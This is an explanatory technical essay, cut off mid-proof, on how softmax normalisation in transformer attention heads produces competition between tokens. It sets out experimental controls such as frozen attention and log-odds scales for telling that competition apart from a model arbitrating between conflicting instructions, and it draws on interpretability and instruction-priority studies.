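# Softmax attention as a source of competition inside transformers, and how it can be mistaken for a conflict between goals

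## How attention weights are computed and why one token's gain is another's loss

Transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models, use softmax attention to move information between positions in a text. At each position, the network divides its attention among the positions it can access, and the shares always add up to one. When one position's share grows, the combined share of the others must shrink by the same amount.

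The arithmetic matters for interpreting AI safety research, much of which studies how a model behaves when two instructions conflict, such as a developer's standing rule and a user's request. Suppose an experimenter strengthens the first instruction and finds that the second loses influence. One explanation is arbitration, in which the model represents both instructions and determines which prevails based on their content or priority. Another is mechanical competition, in which the second instruction lost attention only because the first one's score rose and both share the same fixed total. Both explanations predict the drop, so telling them apart first requires knowing exactly what the fixed total does.

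### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in large models) and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

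In a typical layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into output logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token. The competition described here comes from a different softmax, which is inside every attention head and runs over positions in the text rather than over the vocabulary.

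Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave attention the form that most models still use. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query at the position it is updating, and a key and a value at every position it can look at. The attention score for position j measures how well the query q matches the key kⱼ:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

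Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. (Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into regions where training signals become extremely small.) When a model generates text from left to right, the head sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them no weight. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

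wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the visible positions. Every weight is positive and the weights add up to one by construction. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results,

o = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

and passes o through one more matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues split this procedure into two circuits. The QK circuit, built from queries and keys, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, built from values and the output matrix, determines what the head copies from those positions. The sum-to-one constraint applies only to the QK circuit, so a large change in attention need not cause a large change in what the model does.

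### What a change in one score does to every weight

Suppose the score of token j rises slightly while every other score stays where it is. Write Z for the denominator of the softmax. For any other token i, the score sⱼ appears only in Z, and the quotient rule gives a response of −exp(sᵢ)exp(sⱼ)/Z², which is −wᵢwⱼ. For token j itself the numerator changes as well, and the response comes to wⱼ(1 − wⱼ). A single expression covers both cases:

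∂wᵢ/∂sⱼ = wᵢ(δᵢⱼ − wⱼ)

where δᵢⱼ equals one if i and j are the same token and zero otherwise. The result is standard. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) includes a short proof of it for attention, as one of two textbook identities that its later arguments need.

Summed over all the tokens' responses, the δ term contributes wⱼ, and the other term contributes −wⱼ times the sum of all the weights, which is one. The total is wⱼ − wⱼ = 0, so whatever weight token j gains, the other tokens lose. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) calls attention a "zero-sum resource", which is exactly true of the weights within one head.

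When token i's score rises, every other token j loses weight at a rate of wᵢwⱼ per unit of score, which is proportional to the weight j already had. A token with twice the weight loses twice as much, whether it is part of a safety rule or a punctuation mark. The content of the tokens affects the loss only through the scores that the head has already computed.

How much a token's attention weight changes when its score changes depends on its current weight. The response wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when token j holds half the attention, and it falls towards zero when the token holds almost none or almost all of it. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats these flat regions as a problem for training, since gradients vanish there. They also make experiments harder to compare, because the same change in a score can greatly alter one head's attention and barely affect another's.

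Divide one weight by another and the denominator cancels:

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The ratio of two tokens' attention weights depends only on those two tokens' scores. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a similar property for human choice, that a person's odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates his theorem that, if either option in any pair has some chance of being chosen over the other, a choice rule has this property exactly when it can be written as a softmax over fixed scores, one for each option.

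The ratio rule can be used to check whether normalisation alone explains why tokens lose attention weight. If boosting token A lowers the weights of tokens B and C in the same proportion, the shared denominator accounts for their entire loss. If the ratio of B's weight to C's changes within the head, the boost must also have altered the score of B or C, so normalisation is not the complete explanation. A changed ratio does not by itself establish arbitration, because many ordinary things can alter a score.

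Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, because exp(c) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A head therefore cannot lower its attention to every token at once. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) identifies this as a structural limit of softmax, because the weights must sum to one even when no token warrants strong attention.

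Some designs remove the limit by giving the head a null option, an extra term in the denominator that belongs to no token. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) compares the two cases and shows that the null option scales the tokens' total weight but leaves their relative shares unchanged. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 2, and the null term is 1. The tokens get weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the null option gets the remaining 0.2. If all three scores are lowered by log 4, the tokens' weights fall to 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, still in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, and the null option's weight rises to 0.5. The same change would have no effect on the weights under ordinary softmax.

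### Two instructions, with and without a sink

The competition between tokens is easy to work out by hand from their exponentiated scores. Token i has an unnormalised weight of exp(sᵢ), and its attention weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the unnormalised weights. Adding d to a token's score multiplies its unnormalised weight by exp(d).

Suppose that, for one head at one position, instruction A has an unnormalised weight of 1, instruction B has 1, and the rest of the text has 2. (An instruction usually covers several tokens, in which case its unnormalised weight is the sum of theirs, and the arithmetic is the same as long as a boost multiplies them all equally.) The total is 4, so A and B each receive 0.25 of the attention. Raising A's score by about 1.39 multiplies its unnormalised weight by 4 and brings the total to 7. A's share of the attention rises from 0.25 to 4/7, or 0.571,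 and B's falls from 0.25 to 1/7, or 0.143.

B's attention weight in this head has fallen by 43%, though its score, key and value are unchanged. The head has not compared the two instructions. An observer who saw only the weights might say that A had overridden B.

The second case differs only in the background, where everything other than A and B is now an attention sink with an unnormalised weight of 98. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that takes a large share of attention while contributing little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats this mismatch as the defining property of a sink. A and B now start with attention weights of 0.01 each. The same fourfold boost raises the total from 100 to 103.

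| | No sink, before | No sink, after | Sink, before | Sink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.0100 | 0.0388 |
| Instruction B | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 |
| Everything else | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.9800 | 0.9515 |

A's weight still almost quadruples, but B loses only 3% of its weight. About 99% of A's gain comes from the sink, which held about 99% of the attention outside A. In general, a boost that multiplies A's exponentiated score by m multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 + (m − 1)w_A), where w_A is A's weight before the boost. For a given boost, B therefore loses a larger fraction of its weight when A starts with more attention. A large sink limits this loss by keeping A's starting weight small. It also keeps B's weight small, so an instruction at B contributes little to that head's output unless its value vector is large.

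An identity from Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, shows what happens inside the second case. They treat the sink's value vector as zero and rewrite the head's output as

o ≈ (1 − w_sink) Σ w̃ᵢ vᵢ

where the sum leaves out the sink and w̃ᵢ is token i's share of the attention that the sink does not take. The factor in front acts like a volume control for the whole head. In the example, the boost to A cuts B's share of the non-sink attention from 0.5 to 0.2. It also raises the volume, from 0.02 to 0.0485. The two changes almost cancel, and B's actual contribution barely moves. Anyone who removes the sink from an attention plot and renormalises the rest will see B lose more than half its share, a fierce contest that the head's output hardly reflects.

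Fu and colleagues tested the assumption that the sink contributes nothing by setting the first token's value vector to zero in two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. When they did this only in heads where the first token took more than 75% of the attention on average, scores over nine benchmarks barely changed (70.36 before and 70.38 after for the 8-billion-parameter model). When they did it in every head, that model's average fell to 64.10, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. They call the drop from zeroing every head negligible, which seems right for the 14-billion-parameter model (66.91 to 65.90) but hard to defend for the smaller one. The zero-value approximation looks safe for heads with strong sinks, but in other heads the first token can carry content that the model needs.

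Not every current model has this arrangement. Fu and colleagues sort recent open models into those with plain softmax attention, including Llama 3 and Qwen3; those with a learned sink term in the denominator, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4; and those with a separate gate on each head's output, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. A learned sink term is a null option of the kind described above, so the weights of the real tokens add up to less than one, but raising A's score still lowers B's weight by the same wᵢwⱼ per unit of score. A gate multiplies the head's output after the softmax, so the attention weights still sum to one.

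### Where the zero-sum claim stops

Attention weights must sum to one only within a single head, at a single query position, in a single layer. Even the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, tiny by current standards, has six decoder layers with eight self-attention heads each, which makes 48 separate sums at every output position. One head can put most of its weight on instruction A while another in the same layer puts most of its weight on instruction B. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add in the residual stream, so neither head's weights limit the other's. Vaswani and colleagues gave a similar reason for introducing multiple heads, writing that with only one, averaging prevents the model from attending to different kinds of information at different positions.

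Weights are also only half of what a head contributes. Applying the derivative above to the head's output gives

∂o/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − o)

Raising token j's score moves the output o towards that token's value vector and away from the current mixture. If the value vector already equals the mixture, the weights change but the output doesn't. If tokens A and B carry the same content, raising A's score replaces whatever B loses. If a sink with a value near zero takes almost all the attention, o is close to zero and the change is roughly wⱼvⱼ, so raising j's score adds j's content and removes almost nothing. Competition for weight is strict in every softmax head, but competition between contributions to the output ranges from severe to absent, depending on the value vectors.

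The derivative also assumes that all other scores stay fixed. This holds within one head in one pass but not across the network, because a head's changed output enters the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change its prediction. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention weights of the heads they were not steering. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to attend to it. Such compensation would counteract the token's loss of weight in the first head, and it would act through the residual stream rather than through a softmax sum.

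Normalisation is another source of coupling, and it is easy to confuse with attention. Most models normalise the overall size of the residual stream before a layer reads it. When one head writes a very large vector, everything else in the stream, including what other heads wrote, therefore becomes relatively smaller. As a result, one instruction's trace can fade as another's grows even when an experimenter has frozen every attention weight.

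### Competition among tokens and among features

Researchers usually describe what a model represents in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some property of the input or computation, such as "this is a person's name" or "this answer is correct". The residual stream at one position holds many features at once, but the softmax receives only one number per token, so it cannot process those features individually.

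Features affect attention weights through the score. Apart from a rescaling step, the query and the key are linear functions of the residual stream, so their dot product is bilinear and expands into a sum of pairwise terms. Kamath and colleagues break the stream at each position into features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recognisable directions. The attention score then becomes a sum of terms, each pairing one feature at the query position with one at the key position, plus bias and error terms. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

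One prompt mentions a visit to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two feature pairings raise the attention score from the second "Mary" to the earlier "Sue". "Mary" features at the query position match a feature for "token after 'Mary'" at the key position, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The model adds these contributions before applying the softmax, so neither reduces the other.

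Whether a second feature increases or reduces the attention that carries the first thus depends on whether the two are on the same token. In the first example, the unnormalised weights were 1 for token A, 1 for token B and 2 for the rest. Suppose that each of two features doubles the unnormalised weight of whichever token carries it. With the first feature on A and the second absent, A receives 2/5 of the attention, or 0.4. If the second feature is also on A, A's weight rises to 4/7, or 0.571. If the second feature is on B instead, A's weight falls to 2/6, or 0.333.

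A head assigns each token one weight, which scales the token's whole value vector, so the head cannot attend to one feature of a token and ignore another. Its OV circuit can, however, copy one feature and discard the other. If two goals are encoded on the same tokens, as they may be when a single sentence expresses both, the sum-to-one constraint does not make them compete in that head, and any trade-off between them must come from somewhere else.

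Features on different tokens compete through the attention scores of the tokens that carry them. Kamath and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The relevant heads attended to B largely because a "correct answer" feature was active on its tokens. When the researchers weakened the feature there and injected it into the tokens of option A or option C, the model's answer changed accordingly. The softmax reallocated the attention, but the feature that drove the scores came from earlier computation about which answer was right. Mechanical competition in one head is therefore compatible with a real judgement earlier in the model, and a reader cannot tell from attention weights alone whether the model made one.

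Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method. It explains attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on "competition between the attention scores at multiple context positions". A full account of why a head attended to one token must also explain why other tokens scored lower, and the researchers still had to look for the inhibitory effects behind those lower scores by hand.

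A feature at the query position behaves differently again, because the query enters every score at once. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work this out for activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. If the experimenter adds λr to a head's query, the score of token j shifts relative to that of token m by

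(λ/√d) r · (kⱼ − kₘ)

If r has the same dot product with every key, all the scores change by the same amount and attention does not change. Otherwise, the steering vector moves attention between tokens, including tokens unrelated to the behaviour the experimenter meant to change. Luo and colleagues chose to study queries because the dot product of r with each key captures the whole effect on the head's scores. The effect of a vector added to the residual stream can't be isolated this way, since it changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs simultaneously.

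## How shared normalisation can look like arbitration between goals

Some researchers expect trained networks to contain several drives that compete for control of behaviour, and anyone who expects this can easily mistake a softmax trade-off for a conflict between drives. One example is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. They treat human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reinforcement, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc. For instance, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet that friend. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

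*Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, applies the idea to neural networks that learn by reinforcement. The simplest shards are little more than reflexes set off by a certain input. Larger shards can plan, and the overview models them as players in a negotiation that is partly zero-sum and partly cooperative. On this account, someone might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars because a coalition of shards keeps them away from alcohol until a reminder activates the drinking shard, which takes over. All of this was conjecture in 2022, and the overview acknowledges that the experiments had yet to be done and that the programme would probably not succeed.

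A natural way to test whether two drives interact is to strengthen each alone, then both together, and compare the effects. If the drives simply added their contributions to a decision, strengthening one would have the same effect whether the other was weak or strong, but if a mechanism arbitrates between them or they suppress each other, the effect should depend on the other's state. This dependence is called an interaction effect, which means that the joint effect of two interventions differs from the sum of their separate effects on a stated scale. However, a single softmax also produces interaction effects without any drives, and whether one appears can depend entirely on the scale.

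Researchers close to shard theory have tried something similar. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A 2023 post from the project, with the same title, describes one maze in which the simulated mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. The post interprets this as an apparent conflict between a cheese shard and a corner shard.

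Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the network's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge. The regression used three distances and predicted 82.4% of the choices correctly, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The regression adds up the effects of its inputs on the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't). The result therefore shows that circumstances shift the balance between cheese and corner, but it doesn't test whether one goal alters the influence of the other.

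Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, came closer to that test. He subtracted a vector to make the network ignore the cheese, added another to draw it to the corner, then did both at once. He describes the effects as "roughly additive" and illustrates this with plots of the network's chosen directions, but he doesn't report a measured interaction. The network is convolutional and has no attention heads, so we can't infer from it how such vectors would combine in a transformer. One commenter on the post gave an 85% chance that the method would work for at least one vector in language models, and most of the remaining doubt concerned attention.

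### Two boosts on three scales

The earlier example used a single attention head with unnormalised weights of 1 for instruction A, 1 for instruction B and 2 for the rest of the text, then boosted A's weight fourfold. Two more conditions, one with B boosted fourfold and one with both boosted, complete a two-by-two experiment.

| Condition | Unnormalised total | A's attention weight | A's odds against everything else |
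|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 4 | 0.250 | 1/3 |
| A boosted | 7 | 0.571 | 4/3 |
| B boosted | 7 | 0.143 | 1/6 |
| Both boosted | 10 | 0.400 | 2/3 |

Alone, the boost to A adds 0.321 to A's weight and the boost to B subtracts 0.107. If the two effects added up, A would have a weight of 0.464 with both boosts, but it has 0.400, so the boost to A adds only 0.257 when B is also boosted. The head makes no comparison, and the only scores that changed are the ones the experimenter raised, but someone looking for rival drives could take the smaller increase as evidence that B resists A.

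The apparent resistance reverses if the experimenter measures proportional changes. Boosting A multiplies its weight by 2.29 when B is at its normal level and by 2.8 when B is boosted, so B now seems to make A's boost more effective. In log-odds there is no interaction at all, since the boost to A multiplies its odds by exactly four in both cases. Writing a, b and r for the unnormalised weights of A, B and the rest, the reason is that

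log(w_A / (1 − w_A)) = log a − log(b + r)

A appears only in the first term and B only in the second, so the two boosts can't interact on this scale.

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the share of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in another. The experimenter measures only the probability of a correct answer, so whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how that probability relates to the quality of the stored memory. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Under two of them the difference in forgetting remained, under another it disappeared, and under the last it reversed.

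Loftus argued that if the experimenter knows only that the curve always rises, the only interactions that can be interpreted are crossovers, in which the order of two conditions flips depending on the other factor. More than three decades later, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues returned to his article and called crossovers "nonremovable", because no order-preserving change of scale can undo them, and other interactions "removable". Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, go further and argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable. In the attention example, the smallest effect is the interaction. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) concerns how to test whether an interaction is removable.

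A crossover, in which boosting A has opposite effects depending on B's level, is not enough to establish arbitration, because a single attention head's output can produce one. The attention weights themselves can't while the other scores stay fixed, since raising A's score always raises A's weight, whatever B's score is. Suppose A's value vector pushes the model towards a cautious reply with strength 1, B's pushes the same way with strength 2, and the rest contributes nothing. The head's total push is 0.75 with no boost, 0.857 with A boosted, 1.286 with B boosted and 1.2 with both boosted. Boosting A therefore makes the reply more cautious when B is at its normal level and less cautious when B is boosted, because A then takes attention mostly from B, the stronger source of caution.

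No change of scale can remove that crossover, yet it comes from fixed value vectors and one shared sum. Loftus's rule protects against mistaking the effect of a nonlinear scale for a real interaction, but it can't establish what kind of mechanism produced the interaction.

### Three rivals and the limits of log-odds

In the two-by-two experiment, any interaction that remains after converting the results to log-odds can be treated as genuine, because one boost goes to A and the other to a rival. This method fails when both boosts go to rivals of A.

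Suppose A, B, C and the rest of the text each have an unnormalised weight of 1, so A's odds against everything else are 1/3. Multiplying the weight of either B or C by four halves those odds to 1/6. Multiplying both weights by four lowers the odds to 1/(4 + 4 + 1), or 1/9, whereas two independent halvings would give 1/12.

Each boost adds 3 to the unnormalised weight competing with A. The first raises it from 3 to 6, which halves A's odds, and the second raises it from 6 to 9, which cuts them by only a third. In a study of goals, this could look as though B and C were getting in each other's way, or as though A had found some protection against a joint attack. It is ordinary addition inside a denominator. (If the experimenter uses the reciprocal of the odds, the four conditions give 3, 6, 6 and 9, and the interaction disappears. But that scale would bring back an interaction between boosts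 to A and B.)

Luce's choice axiom says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which suggests a better measurement: A's weight relative to a single rival. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the choice rule based on this axiom is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which is widely used in economics. In the three-rival example, A's weight relative to the rest of the text is 1 to 1 in all four conditions, so neither boost changes it and there is no interaction. The interaction appeared only because "everything else" combined B, C and the rest of the text into a single rival.

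An experimenter can therefore use the ratio check described earlier to compare A with one fixed token whose score should not change. If that ratio stays constant while A's odds against everything else show an interaction, the shared sum accounts for the whole interaction.

The size of the pooled interaction also depends on the attention sink. If the rest of the text has an unnormalised weight of 98 instead of 1, A's odds go from 1/100 to 1/103 with either boost and to 1/106 with both, while independent effects would give 1/106.09. The interaction nearly disappears, even though the boosts to B and C are unchanged. Two heads can therefore give very different results in the same experiment only because one has a strong sink.

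### Trade-offs that attention does not cause

Even if attention weights stayed fixed, the final softmax over the vocabulary would still produce interactions in a language model's behaviour. Suppose two interventions independently add 2 each to the log-odds that the model begins its reply with a refusal. The table gives the probability of a refusal from three starting points.

| Starting log-odds | No intervention | One intervention | Both | Additive prediction for both |
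|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.220 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.262 |

The interventions seem to reinforce each other strongly from the lowest starting point, add up exactly from the middle one, and seem to interfere from the highest, where the additive prediction isn't a possible probability. A study that tests the same two interventions on prompts with different refusal rates could report all three patterns and explain them with a theory of context-dependent coalitions.

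AI researchers have an advantage over the memory researchers Loftus was addressing. He pointed out that his warning is unnecessary when the experimenter knows the exact function linking the hidden quantity to the measured one, and so can convert the data and analyse the hidden quantity directly. For a single next token that function is the softmax, and anyone with access to the model can read the output logits. The advantage shrinks when a study generates whole replies and counts how many comply, because nobody knows the function that links internal activations to the count. The pooling problem from the three-rival example also returns if many different tokens can begin a refusal, because their probabilities add up.

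Layer normalisation before each attention layer, an arrangement known as Pre-Norm, creates the other trade-off mentioned earlier, in which one large vector makes the rest of the residual stream relatively smaller. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show what this does to parts of the stream that hold unrelated information. If x is the sum of several such parts, then after normalisation the part x_α becomes

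x_α / |x|

apart from constant factors. The denominator is the length of the whole vector, so every part affects the size of every other.

Suppose instruction A has left a trace of length 3 in the residual stream at some position, and everything else there has length 4 and lies at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so A's trace has a normalised size of 3/5, or 0.6. If instruction B then adds a trace of length 12, at right angles to both, the whole vector has length 13 and the normalised size of A's trace falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. A later head or MLP receives a much weaker signal from A, although no attention weight has changed and nothing has compared A with B.

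Normalisation can also affect the ratio check, because a change in vector length alone can change the ratio. If B's trace is at the query position and matches none of the keys, it lengthens the vector, so normalisation scales down every score the head computes there. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 have weights in a ratio of 7.4 to 1, but if normalisation halves both scores, the ratio falls to 2.7 to 1.

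Menary and colleagues prove that Pre-Norm leaves such parts independent only if each keeps a constant length and all are at right angles to one another. It is less clear how often real models depart from this enough to matter. In models trained to do addition, perturbing vector lengths by up to 10% made a sharply focused head switch to a different token about 1% of the time. Menary and colleagues expect trained models to manage the interference on familiar inputs but to have more trouble on unfamiliar ones. Adding a large steering vector creates an unfamiliar input, so there is more reason to suspect layer normalisation in steering experiments than the 1% figure implies.

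### What would separate competition from arbitration

For a model to arbitrate between two goals, A and B, the outcome has to depend on their content or on which has priority, though the process need not be conscious, deliberate or in one place. If B's tokens reduce the attention to A's tokens only because B's have high scores, and would do the same to a recipe or a weather report in A's place, the model hasn't arbitrated between A and B.

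If the competition is mechanical, neutral text should therefore interfere with a goal as much as a rival goal does, provided it attracts the same attention. In the two-by-two example, boosting B added 3 to the total and cut A's weight to 0.143. Adding neutral text with an unnormalised weight of 3 would also cut it to 0.143. The experimenter has to match the attention, not just the length, because a long neutral passage may attract less attention than a short command.

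The comparison between a rival instruction and neutral text is cleanest when the outcome is A's own contribution to the head's output. If the outcome is the model's final behaviour, the rival instruction's value vectors also push towards the rival behaviour, which neutral text does not do. Suppose A is an instruction to reply in English and B is an instruction to reply in French. B will reduce the number of English replies by more than a matched paragraph about gardening, even if the model only adds up the contributions. This difference would show that content matters, but not that the model weighed one instruction against the other.

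Mechanical competition also requires both goals to be in the same softmax. Raising B's score lowers A's attention weight at a rate equal to the product of their weights, so the effect should be strongest in heads that attend substantially to both. If each has a weight of 0.25, the rate is 0.0625 per unit of score. If A has a weight of 0.5 and B has 0.001, the rate is 0.0005, which is 125 times smaller. Boosting B should therefore have little direct effect on A's weight if different heads attend to the two goals. If the interaction stays equally large regardless of how little the heads overlap, it must have another source, such as later layers, normalisation or the final softmax.

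The most direct test is to freeze attention. The experimenter runs the model without the intervention and stores every attention weight, then runs it with the intervention using the stored weights. The intervention can still change what the heads copy, what the MLPs compute and how large the normalised vectors are, but it can't move attention from one token to another. In a two-by-two experiment, all four conditions should use the weights from the run with neither intervention. The interaction should then disappear if shared attention alone caused it.

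This control works best for interventions on a model's activations. It is useless for attention steering, because replacing the attention weights with the stored ones undoes the intervention. It is also awkward to use when the prompt has changed, since the stored weights have no entries for any added tokens.

An interaction that survives when attention is frozen can't be due to attention competition, because the attention weights are fixed. It may come from arbitration, layer normalisation, the final softmax or an ordinary nonlinear computation in an MLP. If only part of the interaction survives, the same reasoning applies to that part. An interaction that vanishes depended on changes in attention, but it may still be arbitration, because arbitration might work by changing attention.

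### Arbitration through attention scores

That possibility is the main objection to treating the two accounts as alternatives, and it is serious. Training adjusts the weights that produce queries and keys, so a model could learn to give higher scores to instructions that should take priority. The softmax would then implement a decision already made by earlier computation. Kamath and colleagues found a "correct answer" feature that steers attention in a similar way in multiple-choice questions, though it involves a judgement about facts rather than a conflict between goals.

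Attention scores could also reflect a real conflict between instructions, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones. A developer's instruction usually comes first, so its keys and values can't depend on what the user writes later. But the tokens of the user's request can attend to the instruction, so their keys could encode that the request conflicts with it. A later head could then give those tokens a low score. Queries at later positions could also carry information about the conflict. On an attention plot, the result would look exactly like mechanical competition, and freezing attention would remove it.

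*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory along these lines. It models instruction following as a competition between rules, each of which adds a conclusion when its conditions hold, and assumes that attention concentrates on the rules that currently apply. Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, and the experimenter adds a constant β to the scores of the instruction rules. Each instruction rule then gets a weight of exp(β)/(m·exp(β) + k), and each competing rule gets 1/(m·exp(β) + k). With one instruction rule, three competing rules and exp(β) = 4, the weights are 4/7 and 1/7, as in the two-by-two example.

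The theory also implies that boosting an instruction increases the strength competing rules need to override it by a factor of about (m·exp(β) + k)/(m + k), which is 7/4 in this case. This trade-off comes entirely from softmax, but what a rule says still affects the outcome because it determines whether the rule applies and receives attention. How closely real language models match this idealised reasoner is an empirical question, but the theory shows that softmax competition and content-sensitive selection can occur in the same mechanism.

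The two accounts still differ about where the scores come from. If competition is the whole explanation, A and B would have the same scores whether or not they conflicted, and one would take weight from the other only through the shared softmax denominator. If the model arbitrates through attention, changing the relation between A and B should change a score. One could look for this by holding each softmax denominator at its value from the run without the intervention while letting the scores change. B's weight would then fall only if B's own score fell. The weights would no longer add up to one, which never happens in training, so a large effect on the model's behaviour would have to be interpreted cautiously. But this method is still more informative about B's score than freezing attention altogether.

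Researchers can also look for arbitration by changing an instruction's priority while keeping its wording. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. In one condition, one instruction came from the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, and the other came from the user. In a control condition, both came from the user. Google's Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt 45 percentage points more often than expected from the control, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. The source of an instruction therefore matters, although for Llama the effect ran against the intended priority. However, moving an instruction to the system prompt also changes its position and the formatting around it, and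 either change could alter attention scores without the model representing priority.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then used a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which one was in the system prompt. They acknowledge that some predictive signal was to be expected, since a model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere. By the last token, earlier heads have already gathered information from both instructions, so the classifier could be detecting the result of an attention competition instead of a process that settles the conflict.

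The steering result is harder to dismiss. On four of the conflicts, adding a vector at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a direction can predict the outcome without having much influence on it. The more effective vector could plausibly be part of an arbitration mechanism, at least for these formatting and wording conflicts in this one model. But adding it also changes the queries and keys in every later layer, which may simply shift attention towards the system prompt. Repeating the experiment with attention frozen would show how much of the gain depends on that shift.

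## What has been proved about softmax attention

The main theorems about softmax attention explain why heads form attention sinks and why a relevant token loses attention weight as more tokens enter the same softmax, an effect called attention dilution. A proof can cover every model of a given design that meets its assumptions, while an experiment with frozen attention can show how one model handles one conflict.

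### A task that forces a sink

A softmax head can't switch off, so when it has nothing useful to copy, it does the least harm by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Ran-Milo (2026) formalizes this intuition in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proving that a single softmax head can do a particular task only this way.

Each input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that has no content. The later tokens contain random numbers, and one of them, at a random position, is flagged as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the first token. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo modelled the task on attention heads that other researchers had found in Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 2 7B. These heads copy information when a certain kind of input appears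 and otherwise attend to the first token.

The first theorem is about a single head in a single layer. For any fixed sequence length, if the model's largest error at any position on any possible input is small enough, the head must give the first token almost all its weight at every non-trigger position, on all but a small fraction of inputs.

The proof is by contradiction. At position 1 the head can attend only to the first token, so that token gets all the weight. The required output is zero, so the first token's value vector must be almost zero. Suppose that at some later non-trigger position, where the output must also be almost zero, the head puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token. In a long sequence, several tokens' contributions might cancel, but the same token can also appear in a sequence too short for cancellation. Its weight there is at least as large, because adding tokens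 can only lower it. Its weight multiplied by its value vector must therefore be tiny. If the largest error is 0.001 and the token's weight is 0.1, its value vector can have a length of at most 0.04.

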